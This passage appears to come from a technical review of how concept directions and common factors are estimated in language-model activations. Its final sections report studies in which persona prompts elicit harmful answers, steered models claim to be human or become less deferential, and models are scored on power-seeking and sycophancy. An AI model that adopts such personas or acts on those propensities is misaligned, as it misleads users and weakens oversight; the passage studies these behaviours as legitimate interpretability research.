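| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| PCA of group averages | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
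| Guessing the commonest label | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

The gender column shows how much the choice matters. All five estimators find a subspace from which gender is almost perfectly readable, but removing the one found by logistic regression still leaves gender 98.7% readable. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the activations contain redundant information, so a subspace that predicts a concept well needn't be the only one that encodes it.

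The difference between readers and signal directions explains most of the pattern. Logistic regression and LDA return readers, and removing a reader leaves much of the signal in place. PCA of the group averages and the covariance method return signal directions, which are better to remove but worse to read from. In every column, LEACE matches LDA's retention and the covariance method's leakage almost exactly, as the formula for P predicts.

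Whether profession and gender appear separate also depends on the estimator. A classifier can predict gender with 99.2% accuracy from the subspace spanned by the professions' average activations, but with 73.4% accuracy from LDA's or LEACE's profession subspace. Removing LEACE's profession subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while removing LDA's has no such effect. This looks like ordinary confounding. If the biographies for some professions are mostly of women, the average activations for those professions will differ from the others in gender as well as in work.

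### Contrastive covariance subspaces

A confound such as topic or informality usually varies among texts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, published in October 2026, use this to filter a steering vector. Their method, CCS (Contrastive Covariance Steering), needs texts for several concepts and works as follows:

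1. Average the activations for each concept, and then average those averages to get a common centre.
2. For each concept c, compute the *scatter* S_c, which is the average of (x − centre)(x − centre)ᵀ. It includes both the spread within the concept and the distance of its average from the centre.
3. For the target concept t, compute A = S_t − r × (average scatter of the other concepts), where r sets the strength of the penalty.
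4. Project the target's displacement from the centre onto the top k eigenvectors of A, and use the result for steering.

The method assumes that the other concepts vary along the confounding directions at least as much as the target does, and vary less along the target's direction.

Suppose that toxic texts have a mean of (1, 2) relative to the centre, where the coordinates are toxicity and informality, with variances of 0.5 and 4 around that mean. Their scatter matrix has rows (1.5, 2) and (2, 8). If the other concepts include both casual and formal texts, their average scatter might be 0.5 for toxicity and 10 for informality, with no covariance. With r = 1, A has rows (1, 2) and (2, −2), and its top eigenvector is (2, 1)/√5. Projecting the toxic mean onto this eigenvector raises its cosine with the toxicity axis from 0.45 to 0.89. With r = 2, the cosine rises to 0.99.

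If the other concepts are all equally formal, so that their scatter is only 0.5 on each axis, the top eigenvector has a cosine of 0.27 with toxicity, which is worse than using no filter. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison texts. Including a closely related concept, such as threats, could instead penalise the toxic direction itself.

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark on which a language model rates the output from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. They sorted the examples into five topic groups and built a skewed dataset with about 90% from one group. With the skewed data, the unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the planted topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, 88% of its score with balanced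 data. Deleting the topic direction gave a slightly higher score of 0.583, but this used the true topic labels, which CCS did not.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four benchmarks, covering AxBench's concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, it scored 75–151% higher than the difference of means, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than CCS. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for each concept, which gives CCS more flexibility than the difference of means. This doesn't fully explain the results, because CCS still won in 10 of the 12 combinations with k fixed at 32 and r at 1.

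Twenty-three people also rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings ranked the five methods in the same order as the automatic judge did, with CCS first. CCS led because its responses expressed the concept more strongly, though they scored somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.

The planted-topic test is good evidence that CCS can suppress a confound, but the benchmark results are weaker evidence that confounds limited the other methods. For five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, the tuning selected r = 0, which switches off the comparison with other concepts. Any gain in those cases must come from something else, such as discarding directions in which the target's own texts hardly vary.

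### Breaking the link

The most direct solution is to collect pairs in which the confound doesn't change, and a few such pairs can help a lot. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The model's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 51.6%, about the same as guessing. They then placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences to get a background direction. Penalising the model for relying on that direction, which they updated during training, raised the worst-combination accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty.

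Matching examples on a property rules out that property as an explanation. Text is harder to match than pictures, because adding an insult to a sentence changes its words and probably its tone. A researcher could match two texts for length and formality and still overlook a difference in predictability.

Counterbalancing is easier than matching informality within each pair. It means making the toxic text more informal in half the pairs and less informal in the other half. This works for the difference of means but can backfire with an SVD. If the differences are (0, 2, 4) and (0, 2, −4), their average is (0, 2, 0), which is correct. But their sums of squares are 8 on axis 2 (toxicity) and 32 on axis 3 (informality), so the SVD's first direction is informality. ProFS doesn't check the average projection on each direction, which would reveal the mistake because it is 2 for toxicity and 0 for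 informality.

A researcher can also estimate the toxicity direction in several settings, such as forum posts, business letters and film dialogue. If one setting gives (0, 1, 2) and another, where the abuse is formal, gives (0, 1, −1), their difference, (0, 0, 3), points along the confound. Projecting it out of either estimate leaves (0, 1, 0). This method exposes a confound only if its relation to toxicity varies between settings. It will also delete part of the behaviour if toxicity itself takes different forms in different settings.

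The number of settings needed may be large. Naowarat and colleagues tried to remove speaker identity, a common nuisance in studies of speech sounds, from HuBERT's activations. LEACE removed it completely for the speakers used to estimate the subspace. When the subspace was estimated from 40 other speakers, a classifier could still identify the speaker 54.4% of the time. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers, still with 40 dimensions, reduced this to 39.7%. Reaching 6.9% required removing 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the error rate for speech sounds then rose from about 12% to 17%.

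The easiest safeguard is to test the finished direction on texts that break the usual association, such as polite contempt and friendly swearing in the case of toxicity. The confounded direction (0, 1, 2)/√5 gives one unit of polite abuse a score of 0.45 and one unit of harmless informality a score of 0.89, so a few such texts would expose it. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recommends similar controls for directions that seem to represent truth, including paraphrases and matched statements with reversed labels.

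Passing the test rules out only the confounds that the test covers. The test set must also be independent of the original data, because texts chosen with the same toxicity classifier would share its mistakes. Some properties, such as toxicity and unpleasantness, can't be fully separated by any choice of texts. A researcher can write abuse that is formal, brief or free of swear words, but probably not abuse that nobody would find unpleasant.

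## Can one set of factors describe the whole activation space?

A toxicity direction estimated from forum posts may differ from one estimated from business letters even without a confound, because the network may encode toxicity differently in the two kinds of text. A factor model fitted to both kinds of text can't represent this difference, because each factor has only one direction.

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and form two clusters of equal size, one for texts about films and one for texts about medicine. Each cluster has its own centre and one factor, and every coordinate has a noise variance of 0.5:

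| Cluster | Centre | Loadings | Covariance of coordinates 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Medicine | (0, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

In film texts the first two coordinates rise together, and in medical texts one rises as the other falls. Over all the texts these covariances cancel. Every covariance is then zero and every coordinate has a variance of 1.5, which pure noise would also give. Factor analysis finds no factors and PCA finds no main direction, although each cluster has an obvious one. With three film texts for every medical one, the covariance between the first two coordinates would be 0.5. Factor analysis would then give a factor that moves the two coordinates together, which is wrong for every medical text.

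Adding factors helps only up to a point. Two factors would cover both directions here, but ordinary text may produce thousands of clusters, and a space with D coordinates has at most D independent directions.

### A mixture of factor analysers

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave each part of the space its own factor model. In their *mixture of factor analysers*, each activation comes from one of J regions. Region j supplies a proportion pⱼ of the activations and has its own centre mⱼ and loading matrix Lⱼ, so an activation from it is

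x = mⱼ + Lⱼz + e.

All the regions share one diagonal noise covariance Ψ. The density of activations is then a weighted sum of normal densities,

f(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ N(x; mⱼ, Cⱼ), with Cⱼ = LⱼLⱼᵀ + Ψ,

where N(x; m, C) is the normal density with mean m and covariance C. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that x came from region j is

rⱼ(x) = pⱼ N(x; mⱼ, Cⱼ) / Σᵢ pᵢ N(x; mᵢ, Cᵢ).

Statisticians call this the region's *responsibility* for x. The coordinates of x within the region, ẑⱼ, are the posterior mean from the single factor model, calculated with the region's centre and loadings.

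In the sketch, the activation (2, 2, −0.5) is closer to the medical centre than to the film centre, so a method that used distance alone would call it medical. The mixture gives the film region a responsibility of 0.99, because the activation's first two coordinates are both high, which is common among film texts and very rare among medical ones. The activation's coordinate within the film region is 1.6. Ghahramani and Hinton fit the clusters and the factors together because the factors affect which points belong to a cluster, and the points in a cluster determine its factors.

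Ψ can be interpreted as sensor noise, which is a reason for it to be the same in every region. Neural network activations aren't measured by a sensor, so sharing Ψ between regions is an extra assumption. Sharing it does help in practice, because a region with its own noise variances could shrink around a few activations and raise the likelihood without limit.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 regions with ten factors each have about 328 million loadings in total, compared with 67 billion parameters for unrestricted covariance matrices.

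### Fitting the mixture to language models

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-2-2B. Every region had ten factors. They trained each mixture on 100 million residual-stream activations, recorded while the model processed text from The Pile, a large general text collection.

Training had two stages:

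1. Run k-means on 4 million activations. This algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The results are the starting centres. The loadings start at random, Ψ starts as the identity matrix, and all regions start with equal weight.
2. Adjust the centres, loadings, noise variances and weights together by gradient descent on the average of −log f(x), one batch of activations at a time.

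Ghahramani and Hinton had used a different algorithm, expectation–maximisation. It computes the responsibilities and expected factor values for every data point, then solves linear equations for new parameters, and repeats these two steps.

The fitted regions depend on where the centres start. When Shafran and colleagues used entirely random starting centres instead of k-means, training took about 39,000 steps rather than 28,000, the fit was worse, and the centres ended up at similar distances from one another. Starting from randomly chosen activations was slightly faster than k-means but also gave a worse fit. The published regions are therefore one of several good solutions that the same data could have produced.

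### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others cover a broad theme, such as film genres or emotions. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions.

A language model did this sorting from sample texts, and three people who checked 29 regions agreed with it and with one another every time. The language model also labelled the factors within regions as tracking either meaning or grammatical form. The three people agreed much less about these factors, and their agreement averaged 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finding that broad regions vary more in meaning and narrow ones more in form is therefore tentative.

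The ten factors make reconstruction more accurate. Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centre gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of regions. A mixture with 1,000 regions matched or slightly beat k-means with 32,000 centres. In Shafran and colleagues' reported results, the mixture also reconstructed activations more accurately than sparse autoencoders in 4 of the 12 comparisons, including all three at Llama's earlier layer, although they write that the autoencoders were more accurate in every setting.

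A mixture can fail on unusual text because it must assign every activation to some region. If nothing like an activation occurred in training, the nearest region may describe it badly.

### Is the mixture easier to interpret?

The mixture usually describes an activation in two parts, the centre of one region and an offset Lⱼẑⱼ within it, while a sparse autoencoder describes it as a sum of many features. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations both ways, judged which parts were interpretable, and weighted each part by its length. The interpretable share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the autoencoders.

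The tests for the two methods were quite different. For an offset, graduate students looked at the ten activations with the most similar coordinates in the region and the ten with the least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a clear concept with the first group that was weak or absent in the second. For an autoencoder feature, a language model compared the text with a ready-made description from Neuronpedia, a public database. A feature with a clear meaning would fail this test if its description was poor.

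The weighting also favours the mixture because each centre includes the average activation common to all regions, and the length of that average counts as interpretable whenever the region's theme fits the text. The scores are decent evidence that the mixture gives shorter descriptions that people can follow, but not that it explains three times as much of what the network represents.

### Locating facts and answer positions

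A better test is to change the parts and see whether the network uses them. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies the values of selected features from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

In one task, copying the "continent" part of an activation should change the model's answer about a city's continent but not its answer about the language spoken there. Half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a method that did nothing would score about 50%. In the other task, which uses multiple-choice questions, the swap should transfer the *position* of the right answer, whichever letter labels it.

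The scores, in per cent, are each method's best across layers:

| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Coordinate mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
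| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last two methods are supervised. The coordinate mask uses the task's labels to select individual coordinates, and DAS (distributed alignment search) uses the labels to learn new directions. The first three methods find their features without labels but then use the same kind of mask to select among those features.

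The mixture beat the autoencoders on all eight tests and PCA on seven. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller mixtures than those described above, using the benchmark's own training prompts. They tried 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported results for the best combination of settings. The autoencoders were trained on general text, so part of the mixture's lead over them may come from better-matched data. The multiple-choice results also rest on little data. *MIB* lists about 100 examples for that task, so each region can't have many activations.

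Two further experiments show which parts of the mixture matter:

| Task | Full mixture | Centres only | One global factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (Gemma: continent, language, country) | 86, 64, 60 | 86, 64, 59 | same as the mixture |
| Answer position (Gemma) | 80 | 39 | 35 |

For facts about cities, centres without factors and a single factor model without regions both do as well as the full mixture, so these results give no reason to prefer a mixture. Perhaps the centres do well because the regions fitted to prompts about cities correspond roughly to parts of the world, so that knowing the region is almost enough to name the continent.

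For answer position, only the combination of the two simpler models works. On Llama, a single factor model reached only 35%, compared with 70.5% for the mixture. This result comes from one task, but it is the best evidence that a network can encode something as variation within a region, along directions that differ between regions.

### Two ways to intervene

The mixture offers two ways to change an activation:

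- **Move towards a centre:** x becomes (1 − α)x + αmⱼ, where α is between 0 and 1.
- **Shift along the loadings:** x becomes x + Lⱼv, where v is a list of k factor values.

A centre is a location, so the first method moves the activation towards it instead of adding it. Adding the centre would add a second copy of the average activation. In a trial on Gemma, adding centres gave a steering score of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for moving towards them. But moving also shrinks whatever else the activation contained, so α = 0.5 removes half of the original prompt's contribution.

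The second method adds the loadings to the activation, because they are displacements. This is closer to using an ordinary steering vector, except that the vector comes from one region. In Llama's region for genres, moving towards the centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Shifting along one loading then favours fantasy and role-playing games, a second loading favours television, and a third favours spies and detectives.

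For the main steering benchmark, Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centres or features for each method and had the model continue "I think that" at a range of steering strengths. GPT-4o mini rated how well each continuation expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. They kept the best strength for each feature and combined the two ratings, each from 0 to 2, with a harmonic mean.

The mixture's median score was about twice the autoencoders' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. It also beat the difference of means in most settings. It scored higher because its text expressed the concept more strongly, but on Gemma that text was less fluent than text from either of the other methods. Using more regions did not consistently improve results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised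 method that trains a steering direction for each concept.

### Factors or just clusters?

The steering benchmark tested only the first intervention, which uses the centres but not the loadings. K-means provides the initial centres. Training then moves them, and the factors influence where they go, but the benchmark didn't test the original centres for comparison. The gain could therefore come almost entirely from clustering, or from moving activations towards a location instead of adding a direction.

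Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence in *MAxBench*, a benchmark published in September 2026. They study concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For each method, they draw random points from its representation of the concept, move the model's activation towards them, and rate the resulting text. The score also runs from 0 to 2 and rewards variety, so a method that produces only text about dogs scores badly on animals.

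On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested, the location of the points mattered most. Scattering points equally in all directions around the concept's average activation, without using any factors, scored 1.39, while the mixture scored 1.40. A factor model fitted to the concept's own texts scored 1.58, and PCA did about as well. On the three larger models, scattering points in all directions worked much worse, so the choice of directions clearly matters there too.

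Results for days of the week were available for all four models:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Factor analysis | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| PCA | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The factor model here was fitted only to sentences that lead up to a day of the week, so it in effect describes a single region that a researcher marked out by hand. Its results therefore don't show that one global factor model beats a mixture. The mixture was fitted to general text, and Appapogu and colleagues then picked the region most associated with days. The table supports local factor models but casts doubt on finding the right region automatically, a step that seems to have failed on Llama.

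PCA's results also suggest that the separate noise variances in factor analysis add little once the region is right. One other strength of factor analysis, which the mixture shared, was that it produced especially many animals, plants and other examples that weren't in the training texts.

### Several concepts at once

A text can be about medicine, in French and rude at once, but a mixture assigns it to one region. Responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that the activation is equally likely to have come from either region, not that both concepts are present. To represent combinations, the mixture would need a separate region for each combination, so 20 topics and 5 tones would take 100 regions instead of 25 parts, one for each topic and tone.

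Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Structuring Sparsity*. They embedded circles, spheres and other simple shapes in a larger space and made each data point by adding points from a few of them. The mixture recovered only 38% of the variance of each shape's contribution. When they kept the subspaces it had learned but let several contribute at once, recovery rose to 88%. Their own method, which represents an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional blocks, recovered 93–97%.

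The data were built as sums, so a method that adds parts was bound to do well. It is unclear whether real activations behave more like sums or more like separate regions, and the answer may differ between concepts. Toxicity can occur with any topic, so a sum seems a more natural way to describe it. If toxicity moves activations in roughly the same direction everywhere, a mixture model would split one pattern into thousands of pieces, whereas an SVD of paired differences could find it directly.

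### What the mixture leaves undetermined

The axes within a region are as arbitrary as those of a single factor model, and each region's axes can be rotated independently. With 8,000 regions and ten factors each, there are 360,000 arbitrary angles. The first factor in one region therefore has no special relation to the first factor in the next, and the three genre loadings above are one choice among many. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) points out that the numbering of the regions is also arbitrary. The numbering doesn't matter within one fitted model, but a researcher comparing two models has to match their regions first.

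The number of regions is a deeper problem. Ghahramani and Hinton suggested choosing it by how well the model predicts new data, and Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, later gave an algorithm that infers both the number of regions and the number of factors in each. Such methods can work if the data come from a mixture of normal distributions, but otherwise, according to *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), the inferred number of regions will probably keep growing as data accumulate. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that with even a slight error in the assumed shape of the clusters, the probability of any particular number of clusters falls to zero as the data grow.

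The days of the week form a circle in activation space. A few flat regions can approximate it roughly, and more regions approximate it better. With enough data, the extra accuracy always justifies adding another region, even though there is only one circle. Choosing between 1,000 and 32,000 regions is therefore a choice of resolution. Smaller regions also contain less data. If 100 million activations are divided among 32,000 regions, each gets about 3,100 on average, which is fewer than Llama's 4,096 coordinates, so weak factors may be impossible to detect.

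The mixture therefore can't show whether a behaviour occupies one region or many. Shafran and colleagues found separate regions close together for happiness, surprise and other emotions, and a coarser mixture might have merged them. They also asked a language model whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. It found a shared theme with at least one neighbour for 61% of the regions, and with all three for 20%. The model accepted themes that were related but not identical, so these figures would be more informative alongside the same count for randomly chosen regions.

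None of these experiments targeted a behaviour such as toxicity or refusal. A researcher could run labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through a trained mixture and compare the responsibilities. If the toxic texts gather in a few regions, moving activations away from the centres of those regions might reduce toxicity. If both kinds of text fall in the same regions, the researcher could estimate a toxic direction within each region and check how closely the directions agree. Repeating the comparison with mixtures of different sizes would show how much the result depends on the number of regions.

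## Do many behaviours reduce to a few common factors?

So far, each row of the data has been the activation for one text or the difference between two activations. A row can also represent a character that a model plays, or a whole trained model. The columns are then activation coordinates averaged over many responses, or scores for traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With this data, researchers can ask whether many different measurements of language models vary along a few common dimensions, as Spearman asked about schoolchildren. If they do, training a model to change one trait should change others in predictable ways, and developers might be able to monitor many traits by watching a few directions.

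### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for common dimensions among the personas that chat models can adopt. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 roles that ranged from consultant to ghost. For each model, they took four steps:

1. Combine five prompts for each role with the same 240 questions, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
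2. Have another language model judge whether each response is fully in the role, partly in it (for example, still calling itself an AI) or not in it at all.
3. Average the middle layer's residual-stream activations over the tokens of the responses that are in the role. The result is a *role vector*.
4. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors and run PCA on what remains.

Each role could supply up to two vectors, one from its full responses and one from its partial responses, with at least ten responses required for each vector. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Explaining 70% of their variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The persona components also accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Some of that share may reflect topic and style rather than persona, because they can move activations along the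 same directions.

The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' default persona, the helpful assistant, was almost at the consultant end. When each component is scaled so that the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from the end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

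Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*, the average default activation minus the average of the fully in-role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They recommend this difference of means over PCA because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default persona didn't lie at either end of the first component.

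They tested the axis by steering. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be a person or some other character when given a role such as lawyer or debugger. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering with the first component had similar effects. In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from moving too far from the assistant end cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four capability tests. Limiting activations along the first component instead was less effective.

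The steering results are good evidence that the axis affects which persona a model adopts, but they don't show that personas differ mainly along it. The study's design may have helped make it the main direction in the data. Qwen's 463 vectors came from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appeared twice, once for responses that dropped the assistant's identity and once for responses that often kept it. These duplicates add variance along the kind of direction that PCA found. Rerunning the PCA on only the fully in-role vectors would show how much they affect the result.

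### What would a noise model change?

PCA has no noise term, but sampling noise is probably small for most roles because each vector averages up to 1,200 responses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen with fewer roles and questions. Two independent runs gave Assistant Axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969.

A vector based on only ten responses is much less reliable than one based on 1,200, with about 120 times the noise variance. Ordinary factor analysis wouldn't correct this, because it lets the noise differ between coordinates but not between rows. It would be better to estimate each role's noise from the spread of its responses and give the noisier roles less weight.

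Factor analysis could help if a few high-variance coordinates dominate the PCA and make persona space look simpler than it is. This effect might explain part of the gap between 4 components in Gemma and 19 in Llama, and fitting a factor model to the role vectors would help to check.

### Three factors of propensity

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, applied factor analysis to trait scores instead of activations. They pushed three models (Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) towards one trait at a time, using instructions, examples in the prompt, training on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A language model then scored every altered model on 24 traits, using separate questions for each trait.

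The factor analysis was limited to the 19 traits that correspond most closely to ideas from human psychology. Each row of data was one altered model, with 73 to 89 rows per original model. Each method of alteration shifts the scores in its own way, whatever the target trait, so the analysis subtracted each method's average shift. Otherwise, a factor might have reflected only differences between the methods.

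Diagonal noise is easier to justify here than in the residual stream, because each column is a separate test and there is no obvious reason to rotate narcissism into neuroticism. Factor analysis also suits the design because pushing a model towards a trait typically changed that trait about four times as much as the others, and factor analysis can treat the extra variation as specific to that trait.

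Maximum-likelihood factor analysis followed by varimax gave three factors, which account for about half of the variance. Hunter and colleagues name each factor after its highest loadings:

| Factor | Largest average loadings |
|---|---|
| Narcissism / Claiming superintelligence / Risk affinity | narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
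| Agreeableness / User-caring / −Punitiveness | agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59 |
| Honest-humble / Cooperation / Deontological | honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Parallel analysis supported three factors for both versions of Qwen and four for Nemotron. It supported only one or two when limited to the models trained on sample answers to show more of a trait, of which there were 14 to 18 per original model.

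### When are two factors the same?

To compare factors across models, Hunter and colleagues used *Tucker's congruence coefficient*. For two lists of loadings a and b on the same traits, it is

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two factors' loading vectors. Researchers usually ignore its sign, which is arbitrary. By convention, a value of 0.95 or more means the factors are the same, and a value from 0.85 to 0.95 means they are similar.

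Unlike a correlation, the congruence coefficient doesn't subtract each factor's average loading, so it can be high for factors that rank the traits in opposite orders. For example, loadings of (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) have a congruence of 0.90 but a correlation of −1. The conventional cut-offs are therefore too generous when all the loadings have the same sign.

Each of the three factors had a congruence of at least 0.92 with the average of its counterparts in the other two models. When Hunter and colleagues shuffled every trait's scores independently, the 95th percentile of congruence was only 0.58, so the agreement is clearly not due to chance. But shuffling destroys every correlation between traits, so this test can't distinguish correlations that come from the models from those that come from the experiment. The three models had the same sample answers, test questions and judge,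 and two of them are versions of the same network.

Even a reproducible factor may poorly predict what training will do. Correlations are symmetric, but the effects of training often aren't. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, on a scale based on the spread of the scores, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Cooperation shares a factor with honesty, yet training for cooperation increased punitiveness and compliance with harmful requests, and made models less agreeable.

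### Traits of agents at work

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured 318 features of actions and language in records of 80 models carrying out tasks such as programming and web research. They kept the 79 features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis of the 31 action features gave two factors, *planful* and *deliberate*. The 48 language features gave four more: *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*.

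Models succeeded more often if they were more planful (a correlation of 0.38) and less often if they were more "responsible" (−0.31), which here means writing things like "we", "you" and "please". Newer models were more planful and much less "responsible". None of the factors correlated reliably with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire.

When Zhao and colleagues left out each kind of task in turn, both action factors kept a congruence of at least 0.97. The congruence of the absolutist factor, which reflects words such as "never" and "always", fell to 0.61 when they left out the software engineering tasks.

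The action factors are stable partly because many of the features overlap. Twelve of the 31 features measure planning in some way, such as its share of all actions or the chance that it follows an evaluation, so most of them rise together if a model plans often. Factor analysis also assumes that the parts of the features it doesn't explain are uncorrelated, which is unlikely here. A language model labelled the actions, and its agreement with a human was weak, at 0.30 after correcting for chance. It found planning in 22 of 56 steps, whereas the human found it in 11. Part of the planful factor may therefore reflect writing styles that the labelling model mistakes for planning.

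### From a factor in scores to a direction in activations

It is tempting to assume that if narcissism and power-seeking share a factor, the network has a direction that drives both. To see why this doesn't follow, suppose that the trait scores b depend on the change a in a model's activations:

b = Ga + e.

Each row of G gives the effect of every activation coordinate on one trait. If C_a is the covariance of the changes across models, the shared part of the score covariance is GC_aGᵀ. Factor analysis of the scores can at best recover this product, and quite different networks can have the same one:

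| | Change in activations | Trait 1 depends on | Trait 2 depends on | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (z, z) | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 | raises trait 1 only |
| Network B | (z, w), with w independent of z | coordinate 1 | coordinate 1 | raises both traits |

Apart from noise, both traits equal z in both networks, so the scores have the same single factor. Training happens to move two separate mechanisms together in network A, while one mechanism controls both traits in network B. If scores rise together only because of the judge, there may be no shared direction.

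Linking a factor to a direction requires trait scores and activations from the same altered models. The direction should predict the factor scores of models not used to estimate it, and adding it to an unaltered model should change each trait in proportion to its loading on the factor. None of the three studies provides all of this. Lu and colleagues have activations and steering but no factor analysis of trait scores, and Zhao and colleagues have no activations.

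In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for one trait, and measured the shift in each copy's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of a typical shift lay along one direction common to all the copies. After they removed that direction, traits with opposite behavioural loadings were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. Of the six factors found in that version's behavioural scores, only the empathy factor reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

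This result counts against a simple match between factors and directions, though not decisively. A neutral prompt may not bring out a trait such as spitefulness, and the shift in activations might differ on prompts that do. The test also used an older model and older trait scores than the three-factor result did, so it doesn't show whether those three factors have matching directions.

Some steering experiments find a common effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors, each built to change a different trait of an agent. All five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The vector for persistence raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. The vectors also had different effects, however. The one for autonomy made the agent run code, while the one for tool use made it search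 the web compulsively.

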